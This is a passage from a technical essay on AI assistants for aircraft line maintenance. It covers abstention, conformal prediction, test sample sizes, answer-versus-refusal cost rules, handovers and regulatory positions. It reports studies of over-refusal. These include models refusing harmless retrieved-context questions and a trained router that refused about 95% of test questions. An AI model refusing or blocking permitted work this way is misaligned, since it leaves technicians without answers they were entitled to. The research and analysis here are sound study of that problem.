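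Agreement also doesn't reliably reveal the errors that matter most in maintenance. If the search returns only the passage on unmodified brakes, the model will probably answer "45 N·m" both times. Repeating the search with different wording or on a different index would be a better test than repeating only the answer.

Joren and colleagues used a small statistical model to predict which of a language model's answers were wrong, based on the language model's confidence and a judgment of whether its context was sufficient. The system then withheld the answers most likely to be wrong. When it answered about 70% of one set of questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers were correct over 5 percentage points more often than when the system used confidence alone. For the smaller Gemma model, the gain exceeded 10 points at best but disappeared on a harder set of questions. Even with this method, the risk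 of a wrong answer remains far from zero.

*MuninAI* (2026), a system for research groups, uses a stricter rule. Its reading model must produce a supporting sentence before answering, or abstain. This rule suits cases when the library contains nothing relevant, but a sentence about another configuration of the equipment would still satisfy it.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers, and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. It works with any model that can score the options. The organisation first collects *n* past cases with known answers that the model did not train on, and chooses an acceptable miss rate, *α*. The method then has four steps:

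1. Give each past case a score for how badly the model did, such as 1 minus the probability it assigned to the right answer.
2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take the score in position *k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉, where the brackets mean "round up", and call it *q*.
4. For a new case, include every option whose score is at most *q*.

Suppose a system sorts defect reports by the part at fault, and its scores on nine past reports were 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.90. With a miss rate of 20%, *k* is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so *q* is 0.60. For a new report of a soft brake pedal, the system assigns 50% to the brake unit, 42% to a hydraulic line and 8% to the pedal linkage, which gives scores of 0.50, 0.58 and 0.92. The set contains the brake unit and the hydraulic line, and a mechanic should check both.

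The guarantee is:

P(the right answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − *α*

This probability is also called coverage, which is different from the share of questions answered. It holds even if the model is bad, because a bad model produces larger sets. But it is an average over all cases, so a system with 90% coverage could reach 95% on a common airliner and 50% on a rare business jet.

The guarantee also assumes that past and future cases are *exchangeable*, meaning their order carries no information, as if someone had shuffled them together. A new aircraft type, a new modification or a station that writes its reports differently can break this assumption, and the calculation does not detect when that happens.

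For a question like the one about the brake nut, giving a set of possible values could be more honest than giving a single value. A set containing both 45 and 60 N·m would show that the assistant needs another fact to choose between them. But the set only helps if it includes the right value, and a set of values from other manuals is no help if the manual for this brake is not in the library.

The method can also select passages. *Principled Context Engineering for RAG* (Chakraborty, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used it to discard irrelevant text while keeping a chosen share of the supporting evidence, and consistently kept that share on two research collections. In maintenance, this might stop a reranker from dropping the warning about the nut, provided that such warnings were marked as necessary in the past cases. The method can't recover a passage that the search never found.

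### A trial on aircraft defect reports

Dela Peña, Clariza and Aballiar-Vista (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Decision Support for Aircraft Line Maintenance Using Conformal Prediction*, applied the method to 4,430 defect reports that the FAA received between 2021 and 2023. The reports covered 290 combinations of aircraft make and model. They used a simple classifier based on word frequencies, not a language model, to assign each short description the standard code for the aircraft system or component involved.

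The researchers trained the classifier on the earliest 70% of the reports, used the next 10% to set the threshold and tested it on the last 20%, or about 886 reports. This is a fairer test than a random split, since a working system also has to handle reports that come after the ones it learned from.

The classifier's top prediction was right for 50.9% of the test reports, and its top three included the right code for 68.3%. The conformal sets contained the right code for 91.9% of reports, against a target of 90%. With this many reports, the difference from the target could easily be due to chance.

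That coverage must have required some large sets. If the sets add codes in the classifier's order, a set of three or fewer can include the correct code only when it is among the top three choices. At least 23.6% of the sets (91.9% coverage minus 68.3% top-three accuracy) must therefore have had more than three codes. A mechanic may find a set of two codes useful, but a set of ten mostly shows that the system couldn't narrow down the options.

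A person has to code the reports that the system marks for review and choose from the lists it gives for the others. A person also has to decide on the repair, because a code identifies part of the aircraft, not the task to perform. The system can show similar past reports as evidence. For 68.8% of the test reports, its top ten results included one with the right code.

Performance fell when Dela Peña and colleagues tested the system on stations whose reports it had not learned from. This drop is consistent with a failure of exchangeability. An organisation would need to recalibrate the system with its own reports and keep checking its coverage.

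### How often do the newest models abstain?

The leading models of late 2026 are much better at withholding wrong answers than those of a year earlier, at least when they answer from memory. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* asks difficult factual questions without providing documents. Scores range from −100 to 100. Right answers raise the score, wrong answers lower it, and abstentions do not change it. When the test launched in November 2025, leading models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). By autumn 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46. The later version is also harder because it leaves out questions that had become too easy.

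Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model but not the most cautious. It answered 68% of the questions correctly, and its net score implies that it got about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's figures imply that it got about 59% right but only 5% wrong. If this pattern held for manuals, Gemini would be the safer choice despite its lower accuracy.

Some models are good at rejecting names of things that don't exist. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* gave 57 models invented names of bacteria and allowed them to answer "NA". The rate of wrong answers ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for a small Llama model. A mistyped part number is a similar problem in maintenance, but looking it up in the parts catalogue would be more reliable than asking any model.

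Assistants have more difficulty recognising things that exist but are newer than their documents. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, tested this with the video game Minecraft. They gave 27 models access to the game's wiki as it stood in March 2025, then asked 300 questions about features that the wiki covered only later. When asked about copper horse armour, a model should have said that the documents didn't cover it, but one replied that the armour was not a recognised item and gave the figure for golden armour instead.

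A maintenance assistant could make the same mistake if a modification introduces a new nut and nobody has loaded the revised manual yet. Telling the technician that the new part number does not exist would be dangerous, because the technician might then fit the old part.

Without any search, the models correctly abstained on 17.1% of these questions on average. One search raised this to 56.4%. Allowing up to two more searches lowered the abstention rate to 46.4% and hardly changed accuracy on answerable questions (68.5% before, 69.3% after). Retrieving ten passages instead of five also reduced abstention. More text probably gives a model more related material to build an answer from.

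This seems to contradict Joren and colleagues, who found that models abstained less with retrieval. In their tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieved text and 52% with it. But some of that decline was desirable, because their questions had answers, which retrieval sometimes supplied. Thakur and colleagues measured abstention only on questions that the documents could not answer, which is closer to the safety problem.

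Neither a model's size nor its release date was significantly related to how often it correctly abstained, although larger models were more accurate. Special training raised one small model's correct abstention rate from 35.7% to 89.3%, but the model then attempted only 43.6% of the questions it could have answered.

Xie and colleagues found that search could also undo a correct refusal. Each of their 889 questions joined several facts from Wikipedia into a chain with one broken link. Once a model could search, it no longer gave between 20% and 67% of the correct refusals it had given without search, and it corrected only 4% to 17% of its failures. With search, Claude Sonnet 5's overall score fell from 39.6% to 26.8%, and GPT-5.4's fell from 28.5% to 25.2%.

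How often models correctly refused depended on the type of broken link. They refused 17.1% to 59.0% of questions with a false premise, but only 1.2% to 11.6% of questions that lacked a needed fact. There were only 86 questions of the second type, so each model correctly refused between one and ten of them. GPT-5.4 answered 89.5% of these as if nothing were missing.

These results probably understate what a well-designed assistant could do, because the researchers did not tell the models that they could refuse and turned off their extended reasoning. The chained questions are also odder than anything a technician is likely to ask. When a model did decline, it gave the right reason at least 84.7% of the time. The main difficulty was getting it to decline at all, and a better prompt might well help with that.

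More reasoning is a less promising remedy. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six models that can read images on more than 6,000 instructions for a robot. The models declined 41.3% of the time when the object in the instruction was missing from the picture, but only 2.6% of the time when the instruction could refer to more than one object. More reasoning effort made models in the GPT-5.4 family decline less often. It had a similar effect in the Minecraft test when models had no documents, but with documents the effect varied by model.

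The robot result matches the pattern for missing facts. Models detect that something is absent more readily than they detect that two things fit the same description. A brake-nut question with two possible torques has the second problem, so an assistant shouldn't depend on the model to detect it. Software could instead check whether the retrieved step has more than one effectivity, and withhold the torque until it is clear which effectivity applies.

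### How many tests would prove an assistant safe?

A clean test result proves less than it seems to. If an assistant's true error rate is *p* and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets through *n* questions without a mistake is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still compatible with a clean run, at 95% confidence, is the *p* for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

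The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. After 100 questions without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. Even if webAI's assistant had answered all 166 questions in its test correctly, the result would have ruled out only error rates above about 1.8%. To support a claim of a 0.1% error rate, an organisation needs roughly 3,000 questions with no errors, or about 4,700 with one error.

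Only answered questions count towards this total. If the assistant abstains on 40% of questions, the organisation has to ask about 5,000 to get 3,000 answers. Questions that the documents can't answer need a separate total, since an assistant could answer every ordinary question correctly and still guess whenever the modification state is missing. In the aerospace test by Signé and colleagues, 24.6% of the 1,420 questions, or about 350, had no answer in the text. If an assistant made no errors on that many questions, the result would support a claim that its error rate on such questions is below 1%.

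The test questions also have to resemble those that technicians ask. Results on airliner questions are weak evidence of how well an assistant will handle questions about a business jet. Three thousand rewordings of a hundred questions are not 3,000 independent trials. Old results can also stop being relevant when the model or search method changes.

Grading also limits how low an error rate a test can establish. The automatic judge in the Minecraft test agreed with the majority of human graders on 96% of the responses they checked. That is good enough to compare models, but a judge that mislabels 4% of responses can't establish an error rate of 0.1%. People who know the aircraft would have to check the answers against the manual, which would take one person 100 hours for 3,000 answers at two minutes each.

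## When should an assistant ask, hand over or refuse?

An assistant should ask when the technician can supply the missing fact, and hand the question over when only someone else can find that fact or make the decision. A bare refusal is seldom best, because the technician still has a brake to refit and may do it from memory.

How sure the assistant must be before it answers depends on how serious a mistake would be, how likely the technician is to notice it, and what the technician would do without an answer.

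### Comparing an answer with a refusal

A simple rule needs five quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the answer is right
- *v*, the chance that the technician catches a wrong answer before acting on it
- *L*, the loss from a wrong answer that nobody catches
- *D*, the cost of the delay if the assistant refuses
- *q*, the chance that a refused technician goes ahead and gets the job wrong

Answering causes a loss only if the answer is wrong and the technician misses the error. Refusing always costs the delay, and sometimes leads to a bad repair as well. The assistant should therefore answer when:

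(1 − *p*)(1 − *v*)*L* < *D* + *qL*

Suppose an uncaught error causes a loss of 10,000 units, the delay causes a loss of 10, and one refused technician in 1,000 gets the job wrong. The average loss from a refusal is then 10 + 0.001 × 10,000 = 20 units. The table shows the highest error rate at which answering still has a lower average loss than refusing, both for these values and for a *q* ten times higher.

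| Share of errors the technician catches (*v*) | Tolerable error rate, *q* = 0.001 | Tolerable error rate, *q* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25% | 1.4% |
| 0.9 | 2% | 11% |

When *q* is 0.001, better checking raises the tolerable error rate eightfold. Showing the page beside the answer could therefore help as much as using a considerably better model.

The error rate of one in nine in the right-hand column is tolerable only because a refusal is even worse. At *q* = 0.01 the expected loss from a refusal is 110 units, and 100 of those come from technicians who make mistakes on their own. The organisation should improve the refusal before it considers accepting more errors. A handover that takes twice as long (*D* = 20) but brings *q* back to 0.001 reduces the loss from 110 units to 30, and the tolerable error rates fall to 0.375% and 3%.

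### When a question is worth asking

Asking the technician a question often has a lower expected loss than answering or refusing. If the assistant picked one of the two brake-nut torques at random, it would be wrong half the time. With *v* at 0.2, the expected loss would be 0.5 × 0.8 × 10,000 = 4,000 units, compared with 20 for refusing.

Suppose instead that it asks for the modification number on the brake unit's plate. The question costs 1 unit of time, nine technicians in ten can read the plate, and 0.1% of the answers that follow are wrong. The assistant refuses the remaining technicians. The expected cost is:

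1 + 0.9 × 0.001 × 0.8 × 10,000 + 0.1 × 20 = 10.2

That is about half the loss from refusing everyone. But if technicians misread worn plates and 0.5% of the answers are wrong, the loss rises to 39 units and refusing everyone is better.

The assistant should ask for something the technician can read or measure. "What modification number is on the plate?" is better than "Is this unit modified?", because someone in a hurry can answer the second without looking. A question is pointless if every answer would lead to the same response. For example, the assistant doesn't need to ask whether the nut is new, because it should show the warning about reuse either way.

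### Putting real figures into the rule

Key and colleagues cite some old cost estimates, from 2007 and 2008, of $17,000 an hour for delaying a Boeing 747-400, $140,000 for cancelling its flight, and $500,000 for an in-flight engine shutdown caused by maintenance.

If a refusal holds up a 747 for ten minutes, *D* is about $2,800. With *L* at $500,000 and *q* at 0.001, the tolerable error rates are about 0.8% and 6.7%. On an overnight check with hours to spare, *D* may be close to zero, and the rates fall to about 0.1% and 1%.

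Followed literally, the rule would let the assistant take more risks when an aircraft is waiting at the gate. That is when technicians are most rushed and probably least likely to catch a mistake. Two analyses cited by Key and colleagues attributed 22% and 23.5% of maintenance errors to time pressure. An organisation should set one threshold for each type of task in advance and not relax it because a flight is late. It should also base *L* on the worst plausible outcome, since the $500,000 figure for an engine shutdown excludes the cost of a crash.

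The other three quantities are harder to estimate. A test set can estimate *p*, but the factory flowchart test and others like it involved no technicians, so they can't be used to estimate *v* or *q*. An organisation could estimate *v* by planting errors in training exercises, and *q* by following up refusals to find out what each technician did next. If 300 refusals led to no bad work, *q* could still be as high as 1%, by the same arithmetic that applies to test questions. Most organisations will therefore be unable to tell which column of the table applies to them.

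### Where the rule misleads

The rule treats *v* as one number, but technicians are more likely to notice an invented value than a real one that doesn't apply. *v* can therefore be high on average but very low for forced mapping and wrong effectivity.

*v* also depends on how accurate the assistant is, because people check a reliable tool less. Suppose the error rate falls from 2% to 0.5%, but technicians then catch only 20% of errors instead of 90%. The share of answers that are wrong and uncaught rises from 0.2% to 0.4%, so the more accurate assistant causes twice as many bad repairs.

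An assistant with a badly loaded table may also give the same wrong torque to everyone who asks, whereas a human colleague who misremembers the value affects only a few aircraft. The assistant's mistake could therefore cause losses across a fleet, possibly involving every engine or brake on the same aircraft.

A favourable sum also cannot make it lawful to work from an answer. If the technician needs approved data, the rule can only help choose among responses that lead to that data, such as quoting the page, asking a question or calling an engineer.

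### Too many refusals

Refusing a question can cause more bad work than answering it. Suppose an assistant refuses 300 questions that the manual answers. If 1% of the technicians then get the job wrong (*q* = 0.01), that makes three bad jobs. If the assistant had answered all 300 with an error rate of 0.5%, and technicians had caught a fifth of the errors, they would have acted on about one wrong answer. Frequent refusals may also raise *q*, as technicians go back to their notebooks.

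Assistants sometimes refuse harmless questions (*over-refusal*) for reasons unrelated to missing evidence. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) reports tests of two small models on harmless questions with retrieved passages, some of which contained harmful material such as instructions for crimes. Llama 3.1 8B refused 53.4% of the questions and Qwen1.5 7B refused 4.7%. Llama was most likely to refuse questions about chemistry, followed by medicine and law. Increasing the number of passages from three to seven, while keeping the same mix, raised Llama's refusals by roughly 20% to 25%.

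These rates are a poor guide to how often an assistant would refuse maintenance questions, because refusals rose steeply with the number of harmful passages and a maintenance manual should contain none. But manuals cover explosive cartridges in fire extinguishers, oxygen systems and toxic fluids, so an organisation should include questions about them in its tests. Some of the refusals may also have been right, because the models were instructed to use only the passages, and a statement that the question couldn't be answered counted as a refusal.

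The researchers then altered the models' internal activations to push them towards answering, which cut over-refusal to 4.3% for Llama and zero for Qwen. They chose the settings using part of the test set, so the results may overstate the improvement. The experiment also wasn't designed to measure whether such a change suppresses refusals when the manual lacks the answer, which is the important question for a maintenance assistant.

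A developer can also train a small program, or router, to decide when to answer. In Nunepalli (2026), in *SLO-Conditioned Action Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, the router had five choices for each question. It could retrieve two, five or ten passages and answer under a strict prompt, retrieve five and answer under a looser one, or refuse without searching. Training used this reward, where each *w* is a weight:

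reward = *w*₁ × accuracy − *w*₂ × cost − *w*₃ × invented answers + *w*₄ × correct refusals

When the reward weights favoured low cost, the trained router refused about 95% of 200 test questions and got 1.5% right. A fixed policy of retrieving two passages under the strict prompt got 25% right. The router also scored much lower than the fixed policy on the reward it was trained to maximise (−0.364 against −0.017), so the weights alone don't explain why it refused so often.

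When the weights favoured quality, a router answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, only five more questions than the fixed policy. The test used one small model, GPT-4.1-nano, and general-knowledge questions. The result still suggests starting with a fixed, cautious rule and counting needless refusals as well as wrong answers. A maintenance assistant should also search before it refuses, because it can't tell from the question alone what the manual covers.

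### Grading procedures as nuclear plants do

Nuclear plants commonly give each procedure one of three grades, which determines how closely a worker must follow it. The grade depends on factors such as the consequences of a mistake, the complexity of the job and how often people do it. The exact definitions vary between operators. The last column shows the assistant response that would best suit each grade.

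| Grade | How the worker uses the procedure | Matching response |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous use | Keeps it open, reads each step before doing it and marks it off | Open the task and show every step in order |
| Reference use | Keeps it at hand and checks back, but may do familiar steps from memory | Quote the step or value with its conditions |
| Information use | May do the whole job from memory and consults it when needed | Explain in plain words, with a link |

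The grade changes how often the worker has to look at the procedure. The instructions are binding in all three cases.

The scheme would have been useful before the Air Midwest crash, where the two men picked out the steps about cable tension from the elevator rigging procedure. Rigging an elevator is a strong candidate for the continuous-use grade, and an assistant that followed the grade would have opened the complete procedure.

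The procedure's grade is a less reliable guide for the brake nut. Changing a brake is a familiar job that a plant might reasonably grade as reference use, so the assistant would quote the torque. But the grade doesn't show whether this unit has the modification or whether a warning in another task applies. Technicians can also ask very different questions about the same procedure. One who is halfway through a continuous-use task may ask why a step is there, and a paraphrase would answer that well.

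So the assistant can reasonably use the grade to decide how much of the procedure to show, but the grade is a poor guide to whether it can answer at all. An information-use grade would also make little difference on an aircraft, because the technician needs current maintenance data even for an easy job. Aviation organisations could start by marking their critical tasks as continuous use, since European rules already require them to have a way to catch errors in those tasks.

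### Requests that the documents can answer

When a technician asks for a maintenance task, such as brake-unit installation, the assistant should list the closest matches with their full titles and effectivity, then open the one the technician picks. It can do this even when it is unsure which task is right, because the technician can easily spot a wrong title.

A hurried technician may open the first result, so when two titles are nearly identical, the assistant should show a drawing of each part or ask for the part number. The technician has the part in front of them, so this check takes seconds. If nothing matches, the assistant should report which manuals it searched rather than claim that the task doesn't exist.

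**Recalling a value.** The assistant should ask for any missing condition, such as the modification number, then quote the complete step with its warnings.

A mechanic who has fitted the same type of brake all week will find the question irritating and may stop using the assistant. The organisation can reduce this problem by linking the assistant to the aircraft's records. The assistant can also remember the mechanic's answer until the mechanic finishes that unit. It should ask again for the next unit, even on the same aircraft, because the two may differ.

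An assistant can also give a correct value that doesn't answer the technician's question. In a report in the NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System's *CALLBACK*, a technician had to judge whether adding 1.5 quarts of oil to an engine was acceptable. According to a note in the manual, the gauge's "full" and "no-dispatch" bands were about 1.6 quarts apart, and the technician took this to mean that 1.5 quarts was fine. The technician also found an oil consumption limit of one quart per 25 hours.

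At that limit, an engine takes 37.5 hours to use 1.5 quarts of oil. If this engine had been full and had run for only 20 hours since, it was using oil at nearly twice the permitted rate. The technician tried to find out when it was last serviced but never could. An assistant that quoted the note about the gauge would have been accurate but unhelpful. It should have asked how many hours the engine had run since its last service, and handed the question over when nobody knew.

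If a technician asks the reason for a step, such as why one circuit breaker has to come out before the others, the assistant can paraphrase the manual's reason and show the passage beside it. If the manual gives no reason, the assistant should say so rather than offer a plausible guess.

Giving the reason for a step is risky because technicians may then treat the step as optional. A technician who learns that the order of steps keeps a fuel valve closed may decide that the order doesn't matter when the tank is empty. But technicians already skip steps that seem pointless, so leaving out the reason has risks too. When the assistant gives a reason, it should make clear that the step still applies and that the manual's stated reason may not be the only one.

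### Requests that the documents cannot settle

Suppose a technician reports a symptom that the procedure doesn't cover, such as a new self-locking nut that turns freely by hand. The assistant should point out the gap, ask for details such as the part number, and pass the question to engineering. It shouldn't offer the nearest listed fault as the diagnosis.

The best models contain a great deal of knowledge about machinery, and at a remote station at night their guess may be better than anything else available. Withholding a likely cause could waste hours. A reasonable compromise is to let the assistant suggest what to check but not what to repair. For the nut, it could suggest comparing the part number with the catalogue, since a mix-up in the stores would be easy to confirm. It should offer more than one possibility so that the technician doesn't settle on the first. If a check requires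 opening a panel or running the engine, the technician needs an approved task for that too.

A technician who has run out of the specified nut may ask whether another with the same thread will do. The assistant should show any alternative that the parts catalogue lists for that aircraft. If the catalogue lists none, the assistant should refer the question to engineering or the manufacturer.

This can ground an aircraft over a very cheap part, when cancelling a single flight may cost $140,000. But matching threads don't establish that a nut has the right strength, coating or temperature limit, or that it will lock. The shift manager who fitted the BAC-111's windscreen also chose bolts that looked like a match. The assistant can still save time by checking the stock at nearby stations and drafting the request to engineering with both part numbers, the location on the aircraft and the departure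 time.

A user under time pressure may ask to skip a step: "We leave in twenty minutes. Can I skip the functional check?" The assistant should decline to approve this, show the check, and offer to contact someone with authority. If the aircraft may lawfully fly with that system out of action, the assistant should open the approved minimum equipment list, which sets the conditions.

Experienced people are sometimes right to deviate from a procedure, but an assistant that can't see the aircraft can't tell a good reason from a bad one. The harder problem is that the supervisor may be the source of the pressure, as with the A320's nose strut, so the assistant should hand over to someone who isn't responsible for the departure time.

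If the assistant reported everyone who asked whether they could skip a check, people would quickly stop asking. Key and colleagues recommend confidential, non-punitive reporting, which makes sense here too. Managers could see how many people asked to skip a check this month, say twelve, without seeing their names. They might then find that the schedule leaves no time for the check. The review also describes a study outside aviation that coached supervisors to talk about safety. The share of their exchanges with workers that mentioned safety rose from 6% to about 60%, and safety performance was better than in a control group. Such a change in how supervisors talk to workers is likely to reduce skipped steps more than any wording on a screen.

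### A handover that somebody can use

Answering "I can't help with that, please consult the manual" causes the delay without reducing *q*. A useful deferral gives the next person enough information to start work without repeating the search. The content in this table is invented.

| Part of the handover | In the brake-nut case |
|---|---|
| What the assistant searched | The removal and installation tasks, with revision numbers, and this aircraft's modification records |
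| What it found | Both torque lines and the warning about the nut, as quotations |
| What is missing | The modification state, because paint covers the plate and the records list a different serial number |
| Who can settle it | The duty engineer, with a phone number and the usual time to reply |
| How to leave the equipment | The organisation's procedure for stopping work, with the torque step open on the task card |
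| Whether the manual is at fault | No fault found, with a button to report one |

The name of the person with authority should come from a list that the organisation maintains, because a model may guess wrongly. The right person depends on what is missing:

- *Certifying staff* can stop a release, but their role doesn't let them choose a torque that the manual doesn't give.
- *The engineering department* can trace the unit through its records and establish whether it has the modification. It can also change an instruction, within the limits of the organisation's approved procedure.
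- *The manufacturer* can correct the manual, explain an ambiguous instruction or provide data for a case that the manual doesn't cover.

Nobody in the organisation can waive an airworthiness directive.

A half-finished job is itself dangerous, because a nut run down by hand can look finished to the next shift, especially if the technician has put the tools away. The assistant should therefore help record the open step at once and show how to mark the brake as incomplete. It must take those instructions from the manual or the organisation's procedures and not make up a "safe state", for the same reason it refused to make up a torque.

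The technician should be able to add photographs. Key and colleagues list this among the useful features of portable aids because it lets people elsewhere see the problem. An engineer who recognises the unit from a photograph of the painted plate might resolve the question in a minute.

When the manual seems wrong, the assistant can fill in most of the report, including the task number, the revision, the exact text and the aircraft. The technician should describe the problem personally, because the assistant's description may leave out the important detail. The organisation can then send the report to the author of the instruction, as European and British rules require. Technicians will probably have plenty to report. In a survey from 2000, cited in a review by Key and colleagues, 50.4% of technicians said that documentation occasionally misled them, and another 17% said it did so often or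 very often. The review recommends telling people promptly what happened to their reports, which may be the best way to get more of them.

Handing over a question also depends on someone being available to answer it. If an assistant gets 500 questions a day and defers 10% of them, and each deferred question takes an engineer 15 minutes, engineers will spend over 12 hours a day on them. An engineer with too many to review will start approving them without looking, and a technician who waits an hour for a reply will probably ask a colleague instead.

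### What regulators had said by late 2026

The most relevant statement is in EASA (2026), a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. It covers AI tools that approved organisations use, which would include a maintenance organisation's assistant. A tool may not need *qualification* (formal evidence that it is fit for its purpose) if people fully and independently verify its output. If they rely on the output in safety-related work without that check, the organisation should have the tool qualified to a level that matches the risk.

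Assistants can be roughly divided into those that open the certified page and those that give a paraphrase the technician acts on. A technician who reads the torque from the official page has verified the value, but the check isn't fully independent because the assistant chose the page. An organisation that wants to rely on this distinction would need to show that technicians do check, and EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

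The paper is meant for discussion and isn't binding. It sorts AI systems into levels by how they relate to the user. A maintenance assistant seems to belong in Level 1, which covers systems that help users find information, analyse it and make decisions. An assistant that closed task cards or ordered parts by itself, under human oversight, would probably be in Level 2.

Binding European rules are still some way off. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. According to EASA, it responds to the European Union's AI Act and is meant as a framework that other areas of aviation can adopt later. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that comments closed in March and that the agency had not published its response by September. A second proposal will apply the general standards to individual areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released a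 new draft of its technical guidance, with comments due by 12 August. The draft adds advanced automation, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which have little to do with looking up a torque value.

In 2026/27, the UK CAA is mapping how the industry uses AI and looking for gaps and overlaps in existing rules. Its overview of this work contains no specific guidance on maintenance assistants. The CAA is also trying out AI to help sort and label the tens of thousands of safety reports it receives each month.

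American regulators have mostly worked from individual applications. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes the FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety, which calls for using existing safety processes unless they are clearly insufficient, starting with less critical functions, and holding designers and developers accountable for what an AI system does. An early case was a Collins Aerospace tool that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins chose it as a trial partly because the pilot only receives a recommendation.

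The roadmap also separates models that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in use, and the first approvals will go to fixed models. A maintenance assistant doesn't fit neatly into either group, because its model may be fixed but its answers change whenever someone loads a new revision of the manual.

The FAA's *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025) applies only to the agency's own employees and contractors, and had a cancellation date of March 2026. The *U.S. Department of Transportation Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), from the FAA's parent department, likewise covers internal use by the department's personnel. Neither policy sets rules for maintenance assistants or changes what a technician may work from. Before buying an assistant, an American maintenance organisation should therefore ask its FAA inspectors how they would apply section 43.13(a)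 to it.
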